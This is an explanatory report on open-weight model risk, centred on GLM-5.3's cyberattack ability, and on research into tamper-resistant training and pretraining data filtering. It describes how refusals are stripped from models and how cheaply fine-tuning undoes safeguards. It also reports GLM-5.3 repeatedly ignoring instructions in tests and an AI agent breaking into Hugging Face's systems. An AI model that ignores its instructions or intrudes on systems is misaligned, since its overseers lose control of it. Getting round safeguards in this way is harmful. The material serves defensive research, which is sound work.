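The public outside assessments came after the weights were released. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its assessment on 17 September, 20 days after the release, and rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. Fasano and colleagues published theirs on 29 September. In late October the security firm Irregular reported that the model had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries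 out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular had not recorded a stronger result from an openly available model. If testers need a month or two to assess a model like this, a two-week delay is too short for their findings to affect the decision to release the weights.

Before the weights came out, a test of Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, gave some reason to think the alarm was exaggerated. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites the test, which the US and UK AI safety institutes ran jointly in July. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off. But GLM-5.3 scored far higher than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests, 54.4 per cent to 32.2, and Anthropic later found that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on known browser flaws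 in 12 per cent of attempts.

The delay could also give defenders time to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had the model. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. It began offering free scans to open-source projects on the day of the announcement.

The two weeks added little to the time defenders already had, though. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier in cybersecurity by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Two weeks adds about 7 to 12 per cent to a lead of that length. Anthropic had given vetted defenders access to a model of comparable ability in April, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Most of the defenders' head start came from closed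 companies being ahead and sharing access with them.

Holding back GLM-5.3 also had no effect on GLM-5.2. Z.ai had shown that more training could turn GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, and anyone with GLM-5.2's weights could attempt something similar. Few groups could afford training on that scale, so this possibility mattered less than the release of GLM-5.3 itself.

### Modified copies on Hugging Face

By early September, the GLM-5.3 page on Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads in the previous month, which may include repeated and automated downloads. It also listed 37 compressed versions, most of them presumably made to run on cheaper hardware.

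Other people uploaded versions with the refusals removed. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, reports that in July, before GLM-5.3 existed, the site already hosted more than 6,500 models whose uploaders had labelled them as uncensored or stripped of safeguards. That count is a poor measure of danger because it includes models of any ability and misses those whose uploaders didn't label them that way.

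Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals does not obviously break this rule, because someone may have removed the refusals for other reasons. One developer of software that removes refusals told Stokel-Walker that the software only turns a model into "an answering machine".

In early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. It left up another stripped version by the same person, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. If Hugging Face judged the two models by their descriptions, an uploader could keep a model up by describing it more mildly. But it also left up a different GLM-5.3 derivative whose page describes it as built for offensive cybersecurity. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker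 asked why it had removed one model and kept others.

Removing a model from the site has some value because it makes the model harder to find. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he sees a difference between that and giving everyone a version with the safeguards already removed.

### Who can run a model this large

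GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights. Stored at one byte each, they take up about 753 gigabytes, which is more than nine of the 80-gigabyte graphics cards that can each hold gpt-oss-120b. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, an article for the German site KIberblick, gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum. A version that small can use only about

217 × 8 / 753 ≈ 2.3 bits per weight,

and compression that heavy usually costs some quality.

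For an ordinary user, this is a much higher barrier than any refusal, but people can rent the hardware. At $2 an hour per card, ten cards cost $20 an hour and three cost $6, not counting the extra memory the model needs while running. A criminal group could easily pay that. It would also need someone who can set up the software, but the model card lists several programs that do most of the setup.

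TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reports that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had published the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash by 27 August, a day before it published those of GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion weights, so it needs less than half as much memory as GLM-5.3.

Most people who use GLM-5.3 without going through Z.ai will probably use a hosting company, which runs the model on its own servers and sells access. The company can filter requests, keep logs and ban customers, as can any operator that keeps the weights on its own servers.

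Each host decides whether to use these powers. A customer blocked by one host can try another, so protection against a persistent customer is only as good as the least careful host that will accept them. A host could even offer a version stripped of refusals and advertise it that way. A company that rents out bare machines, leaving the customer to install the model, may never see the requests.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes making commercial distributors of open-weight models proportionately liable for foreseeable harms, which would give careless hosts a reason to filter. The paper also argues that closing access to open weights would, on its own, push the problem into places that are harder to see and govern. Strict rules for hosts could do the same if they drove customers to hosts in other countries.

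The paper favors controls on hardware, because chips are physical objects that governments can inspect, while weights are files that anyone can copy. To keep governments from using these controls for censorship, it would require agreement from several parties before a restriction is activated, public logs, and rules that expire unless renewed. Even if such a system works, it is a long way off.

### What a licence adds

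Z.ai published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell a work almost without conditions. Cornelißen notes that Z.ai chose a different licence for the main GLM-5.3 model.

A licence that forbids offensive hacking gives reputable hosts a reason to refuse customers who want to use the model for that, and it lets the developer sue companies that break the terms. Criminals and anonymous uploaders have little reason to comply.

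Restrictions also get lost as people modify and re-upload models. According to Tse and colleagues, *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu and colleagues, May 2026) found that derivatives on sharing platforms do not reliably keep the original model's use restrictions. Suppose a developer forbids some use, a second person compresses the model and uploads it without the terms, and a third fine-tunes that copy. Someone who downloads the result may break the original licence without knowing it exists.

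Platforms could reduce this by checking where an upload came from and attaching the original terms automatically. Researchers have methods for inferring which base model a derivative came from, though people can defeat these methods with some effort. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), a position paper on what developers should tell downstream users, acknowledges that documentation and legal terms need support from technical detection and enforcement.

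### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai published the framework by Tse and colleagues, three of whose eight contributors work at Z.ai. It covers open-weight models near the frontier, not smaller ones. The framework presents the GLM-5.3 release as an example of staged access, with vetted partners first, then the API, and the weights only after safety evaluations were complete. Z.ai contributed to that description, and the source cited for it is Z.ai's 14 August announcement, which described what the company planned to do.

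The framework itself is stricter than the example. It rests on a point about who can use a model once the weights are public, and it distinguishes four kinds of actor:

- ordinary users, who run models as they find them, with whatever ready-made tools are available;
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on a single machine;
- professional teams, who can retrain a whole model and build agents around it;
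- well-resourced actors, with money, data and expertise comparable to the developer's.

A developer that serves its model can choose which of these people to accept, but publishing the weights gives all of them access at once. A professional team can then remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for ordinary users, though most of those users would still need a host to run a model as large as GLM-5.3.

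That wide access is one reason Tse and colleagues want a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for served ones. Suppose that 1,000 people want to misuse a model and the filters on a service stop 99 per cent of them, so ten succeed. If the developer publishes the weights and all 1,000 can run the model, the total harm stays the same only if each success does a hundredth as much damage. The real difference would be smaller because many of the 1,000 lack the hardware or the skill, but the open-weight threshold should still be lower.

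The framework does not specify how much lower the threshold should be. Developers should make an overall judgement based on the setting in which the model is used, who might misuse it, what abilities fine-tuning could extract, and how well society can withstand the harm. A release crosses the threshold when the first three factors outweigh society's resilience.

On this account, a delay helps mainly through resilience, by giving defenders time to repair flaws. Z.ai's two-week delay did not change who could use the weights once they were public. Extra refusal training doesn't count for much either, because the framework measures what a capable attacker could get out of the model. Defenders could have repaired flaws during those two weeks, but nobody has published a figure for how many they repaired.

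The judgement then puts a model into one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even for versions without safeguards, and the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with mitigations, so the developer restricts or stages the release, for instance by serving the model while it decides whether to publish the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, only platforms, hosts and others downstream can do anything about it.

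The difficult step is moving a model from yellow to green. A staged release can show a developer more about the risk or give defenders time, but it ends in full publication, after which the restrictions that made the risk tolerable no longer apply. By this reasoning, Z.ai needed to be satisfied by 28 August that GLM-5.3 would be acceptable without its refusals. The company may have had evidence for this, but its model card contains none. The framework also lists controlled downloads for approved users as an option, which would have kept some restrictions in place unless someone leaked the weights.

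Tse and colleagues want developers to weigh the risk against the benefits of openness. Outsiders can audit an open model and check its developer's claims, and researchers can study its internals. People can adapt it to neglected languages or run it where data must stay on the premises. Openness also spreads power over AI more widely. Cybersecurity defenders benefit in particular. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face investigated with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 because guardrails on American models, unable to tell an investigator from an intruder, had blocked its requests.

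The framework offers no method for weighing such benefits against the added risk, and it says different developers are likely to reach different conclusions about the same model. It also leaves out the risk of losing control of a model, citing a lack of substantial evidence that releasing weights increases that risk. That may be right, but Irregular's finding that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests gives some reason for doubt. Z.ai can monitor for this behavior on its own servers, but elsewhere monitoring depends on whoever runs the model.

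Concordia AI had earlier written a general framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. For yellow-zone models, that framework relies on user identity checks, API filters and oversight of where customers deploy the model. The open-weight version focuses instead on measures taken before release. Its strongest recommendation is to filter dangerous material out of the data before training, because later users can't reactivate an ability the model never learned. Its next recommendation is safety training that resists removal, which remains difficult.

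GLM-5.3 shares its base model with GLM-5.2, so when Z.ai noticed the hacking ability in August, it was long past the point when it could have filtered the base model's original training data. Z.ai could still have changed the post-training, where the ability grew, or withheld the weights.

### What the EU's Code of Practice asks

In July 2025, the European Union published the final version of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. The Code advises developers of both open and closed models to put core safety measures in place before release. For open-weight models, Özcan and colleagues explain, it emphasizes those early safeguards, clear documentation and telling downstream users about the risks. Mistral, a French company known for its open-weight models, has reportedly committed to the Code.

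Providers of the most capable models, those the EU regards as posing systemic risk, keep their main duties even under an open licence. According to Tse and colleagues, they must evaluate the model, run adversarial tests, protect it against cyberattack, and track and report serious incidents. An open-weight developer can test its model as well as any other developer, but tracking incidents is much harder because the developer will usually hear of one only if a victim, a host or a journalist reports it.

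The Code and the framework agree that most of the work has to come before release. They differ most in how they treat people who modify a model. Tse and colleagues say responsibility is still unsettled when someone alters an open-weight model for harmful purposes, and recommend that fine-tuners and hosts set up their own internal controls. By their account, the Code makes anyone who modifies a model its provider, with a provider's duties, once the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

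That rule is hard to apply when someone removes a model's refusals. Stripping the safeguards from Llama models hardly changed their knowledge of biology, so an uploader could argue that the capabilities are the same. But the systemic risk is clearly higher if the model now answers every request. A regulator could reasonably decide that this makes the uploader a provider and, if the uploader is a company, enforce a provider's duties against it. An anonymous Hugging Face account would be much harder to reach, and the regulator would probably have to go through the platform.

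## Tamper-resistant training: the TAR method and its audits

Regulators and platforms will probably never catch everyone who uploads a model without its refusals, so some researchers have tried to make trained-in safeguards harder to remove. Ordinary safety training may be shallow. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that fine-tuning often adds only a thin layer of new behaviour over abilities the model keeps, and that the old behaviour returns when someone removes that layer.

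*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), the best-known attempt at more durable safeguards. TAR simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights to resist them.

Researchers usually measure tamper resistance in fine-tuning steps, each of which is one update of the weights after the model processes a small batch of examples. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker who has the weights and a limited budget, for example 500 steps. They exclude attackers willing to spend a large part of the model's original training cost, because they could train their own model without safeguards.

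### How TAR rehearses an attack

The main version of TAR is meant to keep a model from helping with weapons by removing its knowledge of biology, chemistry or hacking. It starts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight Meta model with 8 billion weights, and has two phases.

The first phase adds an ordinary safeguard. Training pushes the model's activations on forbidden text towards random directions, while a second loss term keeps its predictions on harmless text accurate. This phase alone lowered the model's score on a test of hazardous biology to 27 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but fine-tuning attacks raised it back to an average of 62 per cent.

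The second phase makes the safeguard harder to undo, using one loop inside another. In the inner loop, the software takes a copy of the weights and fine-tunes it on forbidden text for 64 steps, as an attacker would. It then checks how well the tampered copy can predict forbidden text. In the outer loop, it changes the original weights so that the same attack would have achieved less, throws the copy away and starts again. Tamirisa and colleagues repeat this 750 times. Each time, training looks for weights θ that minimise

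λ · E[T(a(θ))] + μ · R(θ).

- a(θ) is the set of weights the attacker ends up with after starting from θ.
- E is the average over the simulated attacks.
- T is the tamper-resistance loss. It is low when the tampered model's next-token predictions on forbidden text are close to a blind guess.
- R is the retain loss, which is low when the model still works on harmless text.
- λ and μ set how much each part counts. For biology, λ was 4 and μ was 1.

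The retain loss has two parts,

R(θ) = L(θ) + ‖h(θ) − h(θ₀)‖².

L is the usual error in predicting the next token of harmless text. The other part of R is the squared distance between the model's activations on that text, h(θ), and its activations when the second phase began, h(θ₀). Without R, training could satisfy the first term by filling the weights with noise, which would make the model tamper-resistant but unusable.

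The choice of T mattered a great deal. Rewarding high entropy after the attack kept the attacker's prediction error high through all 64 steps. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the vocabulary. It is zero when the model is certain of the next token and highest when every token is equally likely. When Tamirisa and colleagues instead tried to make the attacker's error as large as possible, the model learned to produce an enormous error in the first few steps, and then the error fell quickly.

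Calculating exactly how a change in θ would affect the result of 64 later steps would take too much computation. TAR instead finds the change that would make the tampered copy worse at the forbidden subject and applies it to the original weights. It also treats intermediate points in the 64-step run as shorter attacks, so one run supplies many examples.

### Claimed resistance and its price

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the protected models on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. They attacked each model with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, mostly lasting 500 steps, and averaged the scores.

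| Hazardous subject | Score with no safeguard | TAR before attack | TAR after attack, average | Loss on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 12.6 points |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 11.7 points |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 7.5 points |

With the other methods tested for removing biology knowledge, the hazardous biology score climbed back above 60 per cent after attack. TAR did better, but it lowered scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 points. Developers can reduce this loss by choosing a milder setting. With λ at 1 instead of 4, the biology model lost only about 5 points on other subjects, but its hazardous biology score after attack rose to 39.9 per cent.

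TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5 per cent against the original Llama model. The TAR model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

A safeguard that blocked all fine-tuning would defeat much of the purpose of open weights. The biology model could still learn in one test, where training on economics texts raised its economics score by 5 points and its hazardous-biology score by only 2. But Tamirisa and colleagues warn that honest users have to keep forbidden material out of their training data, or the resulting model may perform badly.

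Rehearsing attacks during training also helped against some that had beaten earlier versions. When the researchers added one such attack to the training, the score it could recover fell from 58.7 to 29.7 per cent. This is encouraging for developers who can predict the attacks, but people who download the model choose theirs after that training is finished.

### Representation noising

*Representation Noising* (Rosati et al., 2024) introduces RepNoise, a method that tries to leave an attacker little to recover, rather than training against simulated attacks. It trains the model to be worse at producing harmful answers, to keep its performance on harmless tasks, and to push its activations on harmful text towards random noise. The last goal applies at every layer, since a safeguard near the output could leave the harmful information intact in earlier layers.

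After fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, the protected model reportedly still refused more than 90 per cent of the harmful questions in the test.

### Running the same tests again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the developers' tests on the released TAR and RepNoise models, considering only the kind of attacker each method was supposed to resist.

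The RepNoise audit used the original code, settings and data, and changed only the order of the training examples. It ran each attack five times. In two of the three settings, the most successful run left the protected model about as harmful as a model that had never had the protection. The TAR audit repeated three of the original biology attacks, two of which had reportedly failed completely, while the third had brought the score back to about 45 per cent. Over five runs of each attack, the most successful run scored above 60 per cent, close to the original Llama model.

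The published figures were honest, since they fell within the range that Qi and colleagues found. But they came from too few runs. Suppose a given attack has a 30 per cent chance of restoring the dangerous knowledge. A tester who runs it once will probably see it fail. An attacker who runs it five times succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.

The attacker keeps the best result and throws the others away, so the developer needs to know the worst case.

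Averaging across different attacks can hide the worst case as well. The first version of the TAR paper reported a mean over 28 attacks. For biology, 20 of these were variations on the same fine-tuning with the same data, and only two used the kind of fine-tuning that worked best against TAR. Both of those got past it. If 26 attacks left the score at 28 per cent and two raised it to 65, the mean would be

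(26 × 28 + 2 × 65) / 28 ≈ 31 per cent,

which looks like a nearly perfect defence. (The scores of 28 and 65 are made up for the illustration.)

Other small changes had large effects. Widely used training software and slightly different training settings each made the attacks more reliable, and the format of the questions affected test scores. The first TAR biology model scored about 25 per cent when scored on its preferred answer letter. When Qi and colleagues asked the questions in the model's normal chat format and had people or GPT-4o find the answer in its reply, it scored over 45 per cent. The model had lost some of its ability to pick the right letter but kept more of the knowledge than the first score suggested.

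Tamirisa and colleagues traced this fault to forbidden material that had slipped into their harmless training data, and released a second version without it. They also found a bug that helps explain the randomness. Their software had ignored the instruction to shuffle the examples differently, so the test attacks used orders already used in TAR's training. With the bug fixed, resistance held steady for 500 steps and became erratic by 1,000. The revised paper claims resistance for hundreds of steps, down from up to 5,000 in the first version.

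The second biology model often produced gibberish when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" The developers had measured general ability with multiple-choice questions, on which Qi and colleagues also found a loss of about 11 points. Scores fell much further on tasks that require written answers, from 74.4 to 4.8 per cent on school mathematics problems and from 54.7 to 21.1 per cent on programming problems. On one test, the model also answered 18.8 per cent of harmful requests outside biology, up from 4.3 per cent, perhaps because the new training had weakened its earlier tendency to refuse them.

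Neither method seems to have removed the knowledge it targeted. In both cases, fine-tuning on data unrelated to the forbidden subject restored much of the ability, which should be impossible if the knowledge were gone. TAR appears to have worked largely by making an attacker's first few training steps unstable, so it protects less well against one who trains more carefully.

Qi and colleagues compare a good claim about tamper resistance to the rating on a safe. A TL-15 rating means the safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and it doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. Qi and colleagues would accept a similarly modest claim about a model, such as that its refusals survive harmless fine-tuning.

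### Prompts miss what tampering finds

Most safety testing relies on prompts. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested how much prompt testing misses. They applied eight methods for unlearning hazardous biology to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then attacked the resulting models in 11 ways, five using prompts and six using tampering. Four rows from their results show the pattern, with fluency measured by a test of long written answers.

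| Method | Hazardous biology score | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Written answers, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

The three protected models look equally safe when tested only with prompts, but they differ after tampering. Sixteen steps of fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods. TAR resisted tampering best of all eight methods, though its answers were often barely fluent. Qi and colleagues measured a much smaller loss of fluency in the released TAR models, so the loss seems to depend on the details of the training.

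Tampering tests may also help developers who never release their weights. Among the models Che and colleagues tested, those that were easier to tamper with also tended to be easier to attack with prompts, and fine-tuning usually recovered more of the suppressed capability than the best prompt attack did. A developer can't try every possible jailbreak, but it can fine-tune its own model and treat the result as a cautious estimate of what a future prompt might achieve. Che and colleagues compare this to designing a building to hold several times its maximum expected load.

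### Twenty-one models under the same test

New defences tended to come with their own tests, which made them hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. The models had between 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights, and five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist attack.

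For every pairing of a model and an attack, an automated search tried 40 settings, or about 7,500 runs in all. An AI grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. The researchers kept the most harmful result, but only from runs that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, the search could pick a model that complied with harmful requests but had lost much of its general knowledge. When the search ignored general ability, for instance, Qwen3-8B's score on the knowledge test fell from 59 to 18 per cent.

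Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90, and most of the defended ones scored about the same. TAR did best, lowering the worst case by 0.12, but it scored about 18 per cent on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with 45 per cent for the original model. About 8 points of that loss came from not answering in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers.

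Hossain and colleagues also built their own versions of seven defences and applied each to three models. Four of the defences made almost no difference on the two chat models. Two others ruined the Llama models' general ability and still left the models easy to make harmful. Their version of TAR helped slightly on one model and had no effect on the other two.

Some defences did much better against a weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and training data that was only 2 per cent harmful. Tuning a defence called Booster against this attack lowered Qwen3-8B's post-attack harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. The tuned defences helped less on the other two models, and no version got the score below 0.82 against the full attack. A defence like this might still help a company that fine-tunes a model on customer data without noticing that some of it is harmful.

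The benchmark has two main limits. It tests whether a model will comply with harmful requests, so it provides little evidence about methods that aim to leave the model without harmful knowledge. Most of the models tested are also small, although in early runs, a 32-billion-weight model and a 70-billion-weight model were at least as easy to tamper with as smaller models from the same families.

### Gradient sealing

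*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, from September 2026, proposes a newer defence based on the observation that a model can perform poorly on a subject and still learn it quickly. Fine-tuning changes each weight according to its gradient, a number that indicates which way and how much to change the weight to reduce the error. Most unlearning methods lower the model's score on the forbidden subject without trying to change the gradients.

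The new method tries to make the gradients small. A language model contains many gates. Each computes a number u from its weights and outputs φ(u). By the chain rule, the gradient for a gate's weights contains the factor φ′(u), the slope of φ at u. In the models tested, this slope is 0.5 at u = 0 but about −0.0004 at u = −10, so a gate whose u is far enough below zero barely learns.

The developer first trains a disposable copy of the model on some forbidden material and notes which gates' inputs rise, since an attacker's training would probably use the same ones. Starting again from the original weights, it then trains with a penalty on each of those gates,

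max(0, u − τ)²,

where τ is a negative threshold. The penalty disappears once u is below τ. Two further terms suppress forbidden answers and preserve ordinary ability, as in TAR and RepNoise.

After an attack, a sealed 7-billion-weight model scored 34.1 per cent on hazardous biology, compared with 34.8 for the best rival method and 65.4 for the unprotected model. In a second set of tests, the attacker tried to teach models facts about invented authors, and sealing ranked first or second among the defences in 34 of 36 comparisons. The sealed models could still learn economics.

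These results probably look better than they are. RepNoise held the same biology score to 35.7 per cent in this test, but Che and colleagues brought the score back up to 65 per cent. The base models were different, but the most likely explanation is that the new test used a mild attack, with 150 updates and a single kind of fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues searched 40 settings for each of nine attacks. The new method also beat RepNoise and the other rivals only narrowly, and some of the paper's analyses rest on single runs, the practice that misled people about TAR.

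Sealing also failed on Qwen3.5-9B, one of the larger models. When the attacker trained on facts that the defender had not used, the attacker recovered 92.9 per cent of them from the sealed model and 90.9 per cent from the unprotected one. The seal was only partial. It reduced the average slope of the chosen gates by about 24 per cent on forbidden text and 11 per cent on harmless text, whereas the theory relies on a slope near zero.

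Qi and colleagues say a defence should be tested against attackers who know about it and design their training around it, but the main comparisons for sealing don't include such an attacker. They also leave out tampering that never changes the weights. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that people running a model themselves may need far fewer resources to manipulate its prompts or activations than to retrain it, so resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance. Sealing acts on gradients to slow down training, which these attacks don't need.

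Developers may also learn more by testing a model throughout an attack than by testing it only at the end. *TamperTest* (2026) tracks a model's safety and general ability during fine-tuning and combines the results into a single score. Tracking the model this way would show whether a defence delays the attacker or only starts from a lower score.

### What several hundred steps cost

Casper and colleagues estimate that the best tamper resistance confirmed by outside testers lasts several hundred fine-tuning steps, although developers of defences often report that their models resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Part of the difference may come from the units, since 10,000 examples in batches of 64 make only 156 steps. The estimate carries some weight because Casper's co-authors include Dan Hendrycks, who worked on TAR, and Peter Henderson, who worked on the audit by Qi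 and colleagues.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that 10,000 steps on a model with about 7 billion weights would cost around $200, or about 2 cents a step. That rate gives a rough price for the step counts above.

| Steps | What they correspond to | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Undoing leading unlearning methods, in the tests by Che and colleagues | $0.32 |
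| 500 | One of the attacks TAR was tested against | $10 |
| 20,000 | Trying 40 settings for 500 steps each | $400 |
| 48,000 | The attack steps that TAR simulates during training | $960 |

At $2 an hour for a graphics card, $10 buys five hours on one card, or less than 40 minutes on eight. Casper and colleagues think that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker also needs suitable training data and some skill. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle the data is, and AI engineering agents are making the skill easier to get.

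Developers can raise these costs, but not without limit. They want people to be able to teach the model new things, and the same process can teach it harmful things. Even against a perfect defence, an attacker could train a similar model from scratch, so the cost of doing that is the upper limit. Tamirisa and colleagues accept that attackers can eventually get around TAR and present it as one safeguard among several.

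Training from scratch is also getting cheaper. The essay uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI that each year hardware gets about 1.4 times cheaper for the same work and better algorithms cut the computation needed by about a factor of three. Together these make training 4.2 times cheaper each year, or 74 times over three years. The algorithm figure is uncertain, and hardware alone would make training 2.7 times cheaper over three years. If the faster rate held, a training run like that of gpt-oss-120b, at about $4 million, would cost roughly $54,000 three years later.

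Suppose a developer wants removing a safeguard to cost at least $10,000 for the next three years, long enough for other defences against biological weapons to improve. Removal would have to cost about $27,000 today if the cost falls at the slower rate, and $740,000 if it falls at the faster one. Even the $200 estimate for a 7-billion-weight model is 135 times below the lower figure. A cost of $10,000 also may not deter someone who can already afford a laboratory.

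Larger models might be harder to tamper with, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of how the cost changes with size. The essay uses a simple formula,

C = C₀ · (N/N₀)ᵏ,

where C₀ is the cost for a model with N₀ weights, and C is the cost for one with N. Each step costs about ten times as much on a model with 70 billion weights as on one with 7 billion, so if the number of steps stayed the same, k would be 1 and the cost would rise from $200 to $2,000. Reaching $27,000 would take a k of about 2.1, meaning that the larger model would also have to hold out for about 14 times as many steps. It could easily hold out for fewer, because larger models tend to need fewer examples to learn something new.

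## Deep Ignorance: leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

TAR and similar methods try to suppress knowledge a model has already learned, and the audits showed that further training brings much of it back. A developer can instead use pretraining data filtering, which removes documents on a dangerous subject before pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large body of text. Someone who has the weights then has no suppressed knowledge to recover and has to teach the model the subject.

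*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough public test of this idea, which used biology related to weapons. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group.

Experiments like this are rare in public research because they require training whole models from scratch. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for the project, said in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the big AI companies could easily afford such experiments but are "incredibly secretive" about how they pretrain their models.

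### A cheap filter in two stages

A modern pretraining dataset contains hundreds of millions of documents, so checking each one with a capable model would take too much computation. O'Brien and colleagues started with a keyword search instead. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological weapons, then searched every pretraining document for those terms. More than 91 per cent of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training set.

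The rest could go to a second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to distinguish worrying material from ordinary biology. A vaccine paper might mention pathogens several times and still pass.

Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which would cost roughly $5,800 at $2 an hour per chip. The classifier used an estimated 0.83 per cent of the computation needed to train the model. That share should be lower for a larger model trained on the same text, because the computation for filtering depends on the amount of text, while training takes more computation with every added weight.

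The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Their strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more listed terms, which was 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. A milder version used the classifier only in the last stage of training, on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, where it removed 4.96 per cent of documents and the strict version removed 9.36 per cent.

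They then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The models had the same design and differed mainly in the filtering.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, the benchmark the TAR paper had also used. They trained the unfiltered model until it answered half of the questions correctly, then stopped to save money for the filtering experiments.

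Someone who knew nothing about the subject could score 46 per cent on the benchmark by always picking the longest of the four answers, so the researchers made two stricter versions. For the first, they dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. For the second, they scored each possible answer separately, so the model could not compare them.

On the first version, the filtered models scored below the unfiltered model but above models protected by circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining that scrambles the model's activations on forbidden text. Che and colleagues had also tested this method, called representation rerouting. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

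The filter caused no visible loss in unrelated abilities. The tests covered reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning about everyday situations, and 53 subjects outside biology. They also covered high-school and college biology, which a careless filter would be most likely to harm. O'Brien and colleagues still warn that removing so much text might change a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss.

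### Ten thousand steps

The filtered models' main advantage was their resistance to tampering. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological weapons, more than ten times as much as the safeguards added after pretraining.

Harmless fine-tuning, which had undone much of the effect of TAR and RepNoise, gives better evidence that the knowledge was really missing. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models learned nothing more about the forbidden subject.

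Manipulating the filtered models' activations was a more effective attack than expected. It raised the models' scores on the multiple-choice questions, but not when the researchers scored each answer separately. They suspect the attack taught the models tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

Fine-tuning for 10,000 steps is still cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one of these runs takes close to ten hours on a single H200 chip and costs about $50. They treat such a run as enough to restore what the filter removed, so they put the cost of undoing the filter below $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more.

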